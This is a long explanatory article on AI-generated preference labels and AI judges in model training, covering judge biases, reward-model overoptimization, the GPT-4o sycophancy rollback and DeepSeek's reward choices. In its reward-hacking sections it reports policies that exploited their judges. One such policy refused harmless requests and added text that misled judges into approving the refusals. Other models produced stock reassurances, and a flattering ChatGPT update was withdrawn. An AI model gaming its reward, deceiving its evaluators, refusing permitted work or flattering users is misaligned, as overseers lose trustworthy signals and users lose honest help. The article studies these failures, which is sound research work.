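The reward models fitted to AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those fitted to human labels, but the policies trained against the AI-labelled models were as good or better. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the AI-labelled models picked the summary people preferred 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the human-labelled models. The gap was wider for helpfulness (67.8% against 76.0%) and narrower for harmlessness (69.7% against 72.1%).

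Part of the explanation is that the reward models fitted to human labels had an advantage in this test, because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. They could learn those labellers' particular habits, which would help them predict the labellers' choices without helping a policy write better answers.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it, even when all the labels come from AI. They gave PaLM 2 L either a short instruction to pick the better summary or a detailed one that asked for reasoning. The short instruction led to the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the policy trained with the detailed instruction in 59% of comparisons. The detailed instruction's labels also agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against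 76.1%). The experiment compared only two policies, so it is weak evidence that developers should check the labels and the finished policy, and rely less on the reward model's accuracy.

### A judge no larger than its pupil

Lee and colleagues also replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy. The smaller judge agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, it chose the same position again in 56% of cases, and so picked the other summary. Even so, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% achieved with the large judge.

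The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities from both orders, which probably helped. If the judge simply favoured one position, the averaged label was near 0.5. Such a label trains the reward model to score the two responses almost equally, so it does little harm. The remaining verdicts gave a weak signal, but it accumulated over about 92,000 pairs.

For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. During training, the judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, with no separate reward model, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. A model can therefore recognise some improvements that it does not yet reliably produce, which was an assumption in early work on scalable oversight.

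Scoring directly also worked better than first fitting a reward model to the small judge's labels. People preferred the directly scored policy's summaries in 60% of comparisons, or an estimated 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest that fitting the reward model lost some of the judge's information, and that the reward model became outdated as the policy changed.

These results show that a developer can improve a small model at a simple task even if the judge is no stronger than the policy and doesn't agree with people very often. Replacing labellers without losing quality probably requires a better judge.

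### How often should a good judge agree with people?

Larger judges agreed with people more often and depended less on the order of the answers.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels on summaries | Same position chosen after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |

Human labellers had agreed with one another on 73–77% of such comparisons, a rate the largest judge appears to have matched. The figures aren't directly comparable, however, because Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. On helpfulness and harmlessness, where they didn't filter the pairs this way, agreement with the best instructions was 69.1% and 72.1%.

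Disagreement among people also limits how high any judge can score. Suppose each labeller picks the better summary 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two labellers then agree

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

or about 75% of the time. Even a perfect judge would agree with a labeller only 85% of the time. A score near 80% can therefore come from an excellent judge, or from a mediocre one that shares the labellers' mistakes.

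The best-known evidence for GPT-4 is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. A month later Meta reported that GPT-4 agreed with its labellers on less than 60% of comparisons. Meta's test included many pairs that labellers had found almost equal, and its own reward model did little better than chance on those. Both results can be right, since a judge may be reliable when one answer is clearly better and nearly useless when the answers are close.

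Agreement also depends on the task. JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of tests described by Bavaresco (2025), compares language models' verdicts with human ones. The models' reliability varied with which quality they were judging, how expert the human judges were, and whether a person or a model had written the text. So a judge that works for summaries may not work for, say, legal advice.

### Which uses had to wait for GPT-4?

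The dates fit this explanation well for everyday chat. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, Zheng and colleagues published their results that June, and *UltraFeedback* followed in October. Lee and colleagues also published their comparison in 2023, too late to have much influence on the first open projects.

Constitutional AI came before GPT-4, and Anthropic's largest models had already come close to reward models fitted to human labels on a 438-question test. Anthropic also made the judge's task easier by asking which of two answers better followed a single principle. Soft labels may have helped too, because they recorded the judge's confidence and so gave uncertain verdicts less effect.

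An AI judge of general chat has to weigh accuracy, relevance, completeness and tone, often without being told which matters most. A detailed description of a good summary raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4%, but detailed instructions had little effect on its agreement about helpfulness. Adding worked examples reduced agreement on both tasks. Open developers could use GPT-4 without first working out the right prompt for every kind of request, which may be why they adopted it so quickly.

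The evidence fits the second prediction less well. If judge quality had been the only obstacle, OpenAI should have been among the first to use AI labels for chat, because it had GPT-4 before anyone else. Yet it used human feedback for GPT-4's main reward model, and its researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness in their 2024 safety experiments.

One possible reason is that open developers had access to a judge much stronger than their own models. Hugging Face could use GPT-4 to improve Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, while OpenAI had no stronger model to judge GPT-4. The experiments with PaLM 2 XS show that a model can learn from a judge of its own size, but they don't show that this works as well as human feedback for a leading model on difficult requests.

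### Mistakes that do not cancel out

Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased fits the errors Lee and colleagues measured. When PaLM 2 L chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped, it chose the first position 94% of the time. The smaller models favoured the second position, which PaLM 2 S chose in 91% of these cases and PaLM 2 XS in 99%. Random errors would have split about evenly between the two positions.

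A developer can largely cancel a judge's bias towards answers in one position by asking twice, with the order swapped. A judge's preference for its own writing, called self-preference or self-enhancement bias, is harder to remove because the developer can't swap which model wrote each answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and that Anthropic's Claude v1 favoured its own by about 25%. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to decide whether the effect was real.

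If the bias is real, using the same model to label training data and grade the result can hide its effect. The policy learns to produce the kind of answers the judge overrates, then scores well because the same judge grades it. This may have happened with Zephyr, for which GPT-4 did both the labelling and the grading.

Collecting more verdicts from the same AI judge won't necessarily fix its mistakes. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspected the more random explanations were worse. Averaging works best when mistakes are independent, as they may be among 16 people but probably aren't among 16 answers from one model.

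Human judgments were biased too, since length had a large effect on how human evaluators judged the summaries. But Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify an AI judge's biases. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Did the models learn from the verdicts or from the answers?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival explanation for some of the success of AI feedback. Open developers often fine-tuned their models on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained them on preference labels from GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage might have come mainly from switching to GPT-4, the stronger model. If so, fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers should work as well as learning from its preference labels.

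Sharma and colleagues tested this with several open models and one set of prompts. In the usual recipe, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the rest, GPT-4 chose between a GPT-3.5 answer and the model's own, and the researchers trained the model on those choices with DPO. This often raised its win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But a model that imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better, with no preference labels. When the model first imitated GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, training it on GPT-4's choices gave little further improvement. The results were much the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

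The test should have favoured preference training, because the same model, using the same instructions, supplied the verdicts for training and graded the finished policies. Zephyr was trained in a similar way, first to imitate GPT-3.5 and then on GPT-4's scores. Some of the improvement from the second stage may therefore have made up for weak examples in the first.

A later experiment, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), removed the judge. It collected answers from 30 open models and compared ways of turning them into preference pairs. It then used each set to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains in percentage points. The policy's gain is an average over four tests, and the reward model's is measured on RewardBench 2, which tests judging ability.

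| How they chose and labelled the pairs | Answers judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four random answers against one of the others, as in *UltraFeedback* | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A pair with a large predicted difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen3 model's answer always preferred to a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

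The best policy was trained on pairs of answers that no judge had read. The researchers assumed that the answer from Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version was better than the one from its 0.6-billion-parameter version. Much of this policy's lead came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, and the method did much worse when either of two alternatives replaced DPO. Still, the result shows that a policy can learn a great deal from the contrast between strong and weak writing, even without any judgment of the particular answers.

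The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every comparison was between the same two models. A reward model has to score many kinds of answers, and it learns little about why an answer is good from pairs in which the same model's answer is always preferred.

Copying a stronger model can therefore explain part of what open developers gained, but not every success. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the judge was the starting policy, so there was no stronger model to copy. Anthropic's judge for Constitutional AI likewise chose between answers the model in training had written.

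Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model can need more compute to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both first. Developers adopted comparisons from human labelling, and one of the main reasons for using them is weaker when the labeller is an AI model.

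### Training a model to judge

The first AI judges were general-purpose models instructed to judge answers. Researchers later trained models specifically for judging, including generative reward models. DeepSeek-GRM (2025), a generalist judge from DeepSeek, writes principles suited to each request and uses them to critique the answers. It can also judge a set of answers several times and combine the results.

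Better general ability has made both kinds of judge more accurate. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models solved problems with how well they judged other models' solutions, and found that better solvers were generally better judges. When the models were given the correct answer, their judging accuracy rose to about 95% in every case, so not knowing the answer had been the main obstacle. This supports the argument in *UltraFeedback* that AI labels improve as models do. It also suggests that a judge will struggle with problems it cannot solve.

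The judges still chose the wrong answer for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly on their own, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues trained a small judge to solve each problem before comparing the answers, giving half the reward for its solution and half for its verdict. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%.

Two common benchmarks test whether a judge picks the better of two answers. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while RM-Bench also checks whether an attractive style can mislead the judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compares several judges, including the team's own, STEP-GRM. Some of the results follow.

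| Judge | How it judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | General model with instructions | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | General model with instructions | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Trained to give a score only | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to write an assessment | 85.2% | 70.2% |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | Trained to write an assessment | 87.2% | 75.7% |

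With 8 billion parameters, STEP-GRM outscored GPT-4o on both tests. But the comparison used general models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether specialised judges still have an advantage over the best models of 2026. The choice of test also matters a lot, since the Skywork model came first on RewardBench but scored more than 26 points lower on RM-Bench.

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench that mostly asks a judge to pick the best of four answers. Melikidze and colleagues used it to help choose the judge for their experiments, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The judge marked each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Instead of taking the most likely mark, they weighted every possible mark k by the probability the judge gave it:

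score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

This raised the judge's result on RewardBench 2 from 69.8% to 74.4%, largely because the weighted scores could separate answers that would otherwise have tied.

A smaller Skywork reward model scored even higher on the benchmark. But when the researchers used its scores to label training pairs, the resulting policies were significantly worse, so they kept the Qwen3 judge. They give no figures for these early experiments, but the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the more accurate reward model did not produce the better policy.

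Having an AI judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't always improve the verdict. It raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with people on summaries, but lowered the Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%. In 88% of cases, the Qwen3 judge finished reasoning with all its probability on a single mark for every quality of both answers, which removed the distinctions that weighting marks by their probability was meant to capture. Reasoning also made the judge about 15 times slower.

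### Correct verdicts for poor reasons

Wang and colleagues found that AI judges choosing between two answers often pick the right one but give a flawed critique. This was very rare in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to guess the correct answer.

Rewarding only the final choice can make this problem worse. Chen and colleagues trained a judge to compare answers on several criteria before choosing a winner. When they rewarded only correct final choices, the judge's accuracy on those choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They suggest that such a judge can pick a winner from cues such as length and then generate reasons to fit that choice. When they also supervised the criteria and the separate comparisons, accuracy rose to 76.7% for the final choice and 65.8% for the criteria.

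This matters little to a developer that needs only a preference label, but more to one that uses the judge's marks on separate criteria as rewards or reads its explanations to find out what a model is doing wrong. Wang's and Chen's teams both used Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, in which people had compared answers and explained their choices, so the teams' judges reduce the need for new human labels partly by learning from existing ones.

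### Judging research proposals

AI judges remain much weaker on some expert work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task with no automatic check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Good human labels took considerable work. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with those in another pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, when Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences. Baig and colleagues then selected proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 comparisons with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

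The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. It matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, which implies only about four matches among the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on same-question pairs, models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question.

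Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the results can't reliably rank the models.

The time limits may have lowered both human and AI performance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 appeared to write little reasoning and had no web search. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed.

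## Did overoptimization push developers towards AI judges?

A reward model that scores ordinary answers accurately can still overrate others, and because training reinforces whatever scores well, the policy gradually learns to produce those overrated answers. OpenAI was using a KL penalty to guard against this as early as 2020. Overoptimization could have pushed developers towards AI judges if AI labels produced reward models that were harder to exploit, or if they made it affordable to replace a reward model before it failed. There is some support for the second explanation, but policies have exploited AI judges in much the same way as reward models fitted to human labels.

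### A model in place of the people

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know how good the policy's answers are throughout training, and asking people that often is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human judges. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth of the resulting labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

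They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy generates n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To compare the two methods on one scale, they measured how far each moved the answers from the starting policy's, using d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

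With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting policy's score is set to zero. Roughly, a reflects how much the proxy improves the answers at first, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they chose the one for best-of-n sampling using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for values up to 60,000.

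If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.5) = 1.25. It returns to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting policy's. Reaching the peak means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, while reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion, so nobody is likely to get there by sampling. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because without a KL penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If a = 1 and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4.

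Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. OpenAI had seen policies do this in other experiments.

### What more labels can fix

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their errors did less damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but beyond that point more labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

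Gao and colleagues tested two policy sizes and found that the larger policy gained less from training but did not exploit the proxy more. They also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

Nothing in the experiment favours AI labels over human ones. The gold labels came from a model and always ranked the higher-scoring answer first, so they never contradicted each other, yet the policies still overoptimized the proxies. Overoptimization therefore does not require inconsistent labellers. It happens because the proxy is an imperfect copy of the judge, whether that judge is a person or a model. The experiment's main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it leaves out the gap between what the labels reward and what people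 actually want. Switching to AI labels could widen or narrow that gap.

The results do give developers a reason to want more labels, and fresh ones. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in k rounds, each with a new reward model fitted to the current policy's answers. If every round behaves alike and the distances add up, then

gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

In the example with b = 0.5, the policy's score falls back to zero at d = 7.4 with a single reward model. With four rounds covering the same distance, the score would be 5.1. The researchers had not tested this prediction, and they expected it to fail when the rounds became very short.

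Every extra round needs labels for answers that nobody has judged yet, and AI labels are cheap enough to make many rounds affordable. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues said they had found it valuable to keep updating a reward model with human feedback on the policy's latest answers, and suggested that AI feedback could "fully automate the process". They proposed this for later work, and it was not one of their four stated motives. In their reported experiments, the AI judge compared answers that the model had written before reinforcement learning began.

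This explanation fits other developers' choices less well. Meta paid people for its fresh labels, and Hugging Face used no fresh labels for Zephyr. Overoptimization gave developers a reason to collect labels repeatedly, but the developers best known for adopting AI labels in 2023 mostly collected them once.

### Scoring without a reward model

When an AI judge scores answers directly during training, as in one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, there is no reward model to go out of date. Their judge scored each answer by averaging the marks from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability it gave to each mark. If it gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the answer scored 7.4.

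When Lee and colleagues trained a policy directly on an AI judge's scores, people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when they fitted a reward model to the same judge's labels. They thought the reward model's staleness explained only part of the gap. To measure how much, they would have needed to train another policy while repeatedly refitting its reward model.

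Direct scoring also requires the judge to read every answer the policy writes, which gives developers a reason to choose a judge that needs little computing power. Lee and colleagues used the smallest version of PaLM 2 for this reason.

### AI judges under pressure

AI labels do not prevent overoptimization, as Bai and colleagues found early on with their constitutional models. When they trained these models for too long, the models could include stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their replies to harmful prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user they were "valued and worthy". Bai and colleagues called this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and cited Gao and colleagues.

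Besides rewording the principles, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used 16 different principles to produce the labels, which made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. The reward model had also learned from human labels for helpfulness, so the AI labels may not be the only cause of the model's stock reassurances. But the reassurances appeared in replies to harmful prompts, where AI had supplied the labels.

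A later experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested direct scoring for much longer. It used GPT-4o mini to score every new answer against a rubric while training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, scored the Qwen3 model's answers to a separate set of questions.

On medical questions, scores from both judges rose until about step 240. Claude's scores then fell from 31.2% to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. The researchers call this reward hacking, a common term for when a policy exploits flaws in its reward. Many of the rubrics shared generic criteria, such as being well organised, and a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one of these gets credit on every prompt that uses it.

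Claude's scores are not ground truth either. A constant bias would have made them all too high or too low, but it could not explain why they fell while GPT-4o mini's rose. A bias that changed as the policy changed could explain this, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison alone does not rule it out.

They then tried omitting a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step, so that no criterion always affected it. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

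| Criteria left out at each step | Medical: best mark | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best mark | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The change helped most in science, where marks still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points with the whole rubric.

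*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with an AI model as the gold judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored answers, and researchers from Meta and Yale trained smaller judges to predict its scores. When those judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy had badly exploited its judge by the end of training. Larger judges delayed the exploitation and let the policy reach a higher peak, but did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty or rubrics written by the gold judge.

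Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better, because the gold judge's scores kept rising throughout training, but one policy had learned to fool both the gold judge and the judge used in training. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that misled the judges into approving the refusals. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

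The reasoning judges had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, which may be why the same text got undeserved high scores from both. Judges trained without those examples of reasoning failed in the usual way, as their own scores rose while the gold judge's stayed low. A falling gold score is therefore still a useful warning, but when the gold judge is also a model, its score can rise without the answers being good. In this case, people found the problem by reading the answers.

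### How often do policies find a weakness?

A policy may exploit its judge slowly or not at all. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge's scores, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. Policies exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. In those cases, ordinary training reinforced the feature along with the qualities that made the answers good.

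Training raised one model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when no bias was planted, but lowered it to 36.1 when the reward included the bonus for self-praise. Some of the affected models, however, lost little on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. The researchers suspect that this judge rewarded the same features.

Judges also differ in how easily a policy can exploit them. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, compared three AI judges' verdicts with a rule-based check of whether the agent had completed its task. Over 75 training steps, the check did not confirm 2.9 percentage points of the apparent improvement with one judge, 4.2 with another and 25.0 with the third.

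*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes 36 main training runs with an AI judge as the only reward, and analyses 12 runs in which the policy exploited its judge. A policy has to come across a weakness before it can learn to use it. In one test, the researchers built a judge with a deliberate loophole, but the policy produced only five answers of the kinds they were tracking in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the loophole.

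Explicit rules may offer some protection against reward hacking. *AutoRule* (2025) extracted rules from preference data, including *UltraFeedback*, and rewarded the policy for following them. It reports that these rewards resisted hacking on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompts over two passes through the training data. That supports writing down what a judge should look for, though Liu and colleagues' failure with rubrics suggests that written criteria are not enough on their own.

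### When users' approval misled OpenAI

Training on human feedback can also go wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

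This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings or say whether the main reward signal came from human labels, AI labels or both. The episode still illustrates the gap that Gao and colleagues' experiment left out. A thumbs-up can accurately record what someone liked at that moment but be a poor guide to what was good for them, and collecting more such ratings would not correct the error.

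OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. Afterwards it promised to test specifically for sycophancy and to give hands-on testing more weight, so its remedy included more human judgment, from people looking for a different kind of problem.

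### DeepSeek chooses checks

The clearest case of overoptimization changing a released model's training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards. One was for a correct answer or working code, and the other, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

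DeepSeek avoided neural reward models (those that are themselves neural networks) for these tasks because it had found that policies could exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that retraining them would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Gao and colleagues' curves, a policy that keeps moving away from its starting point eventually passes the peak, which suggests why a developer planning such a long run would worry about an imperfect reward model.

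DeepSeek also wanted the second model, R1, to be generally helpful, but it had no such rules for helpfulness, so it used AI labels. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall. It then trained a reward model on these pairs.

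DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In one example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The shorter training still seems to have worked. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during the final stage, though an AI judge scored that test too.

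Overoptimization explains why DeepSeek chose automatic checks over reward models for reasoning and limited training against its AI-labelled reward model. It does not explain why DeepSeek used AI labels for helpfulness, because human labels would have carried the same risk and DeepSeek did not claim its AI labels were harder to exploit.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) more directly gives overoptimization as a reason for making a reward model work more like an AI judge. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they resisted manipulation. For other questions, it trained a reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward, and said that this helped reduce reward hacking on specific tasks. Liu and colleagues' later results partly support the use of reasoning, since reasoning judges resisted the usual kind of exploitation, but a policy could still learn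 to fool them in other ways.

Developers can also combine automatic checks and AI judges when grading a single answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Huawei used a program to check each criterion where possible and an AI judge to mark the rest. A language model first extracted the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, so it could not copy the correct one. In their tests, this reduced the number of failed answers that wrongly received credit. Automatic checks also have weaknesses, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking in training that relies on them.

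DeepSeek saw no dependable way to scale up reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. For these tasks, it had people create examples for R1 to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Concern about overoptimization gave DeepSeek a reason to keep using human work on them.

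## Did reasoning and agent tasks make human labels impractical?

DeepSeek rewarded R1's mathematics and code with automatic checks, and its general helpfulness with AI labels. A practical explanation for both departures from human labelling could be that solutions grew longer, fewer people could follow them, and reinforcement learning needed scores for new answers at every training step. If this explanation is right, developers should have stopped using human labels first on the tasks that took longest to judge, and only after they began training models on those tasks.

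### A million labels on single steps

In May 2023, when AI judges were already helping to train models for safety, OpenAI was still paying people to judge mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), they labelled individual steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a difficult set with known answers. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels remained after the researchers removed quality-control questions and steps that labellers could not complete.

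"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two ways of training a reward model. Outcome supervision marks a whole solution right or wrong, which a program can do by checking the final answer. Process supervision marks every step, and the researchers used people for this because they saw "no simple way to automate" it. Step labels show where a solution went wrong and can catch a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

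Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer but no model solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 75% of 30 test questions. After collecting the first 5% of the data, the team saved time by mostly showing labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, and by ending each task at the first mistake. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

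The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.98, the solution gets a score of 0.82. If it gives one of those steps a probability of 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.08.

This reward model picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when choosing among many solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

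The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not clean. OpenAI had just bought a million human labels, but a clean comparison needed many more, and the researchers considered human ones too expensive. They used their large process reward model to label solutions for smaller reward models instead, and the models trained on step labels still did better than those trained on outcome labels.

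### Step labels from an answer key

Seven months later, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced step labels without people. The paper cited cost, since judging complex reasoning takes skilled annotators.

Their method defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A second model, the completer, takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it eight times. A program then compares the eight final answers with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

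hard label = 1 if any completion is correct, otherwise 0

soft label = correct completions / all completions

If three of the eight completions are correct, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The researchers used hard labels, which were simpler to train on and worked about as well.

To check the labels, they marked by hand 160 steps from solutions to grade-school problems. With four completions per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More completions made them less accurate, probably because a completer that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right answer after a bad step. A sound step can also be mislabelled, because it gets a 0 if the completer cannot solve the rest of the problem.

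Reinforcement learning with the step scores raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward model trained only on final answers. The automatic labels also trained a better reward model for MATH than OpenAI's human labels did, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate. There were four times as many automatic labels, and OpenAI's labellers had judged GPT-4's solutions, which differed from those of the open models in the test. The researchers acknowledge both differences and leave a full comparison to later work.

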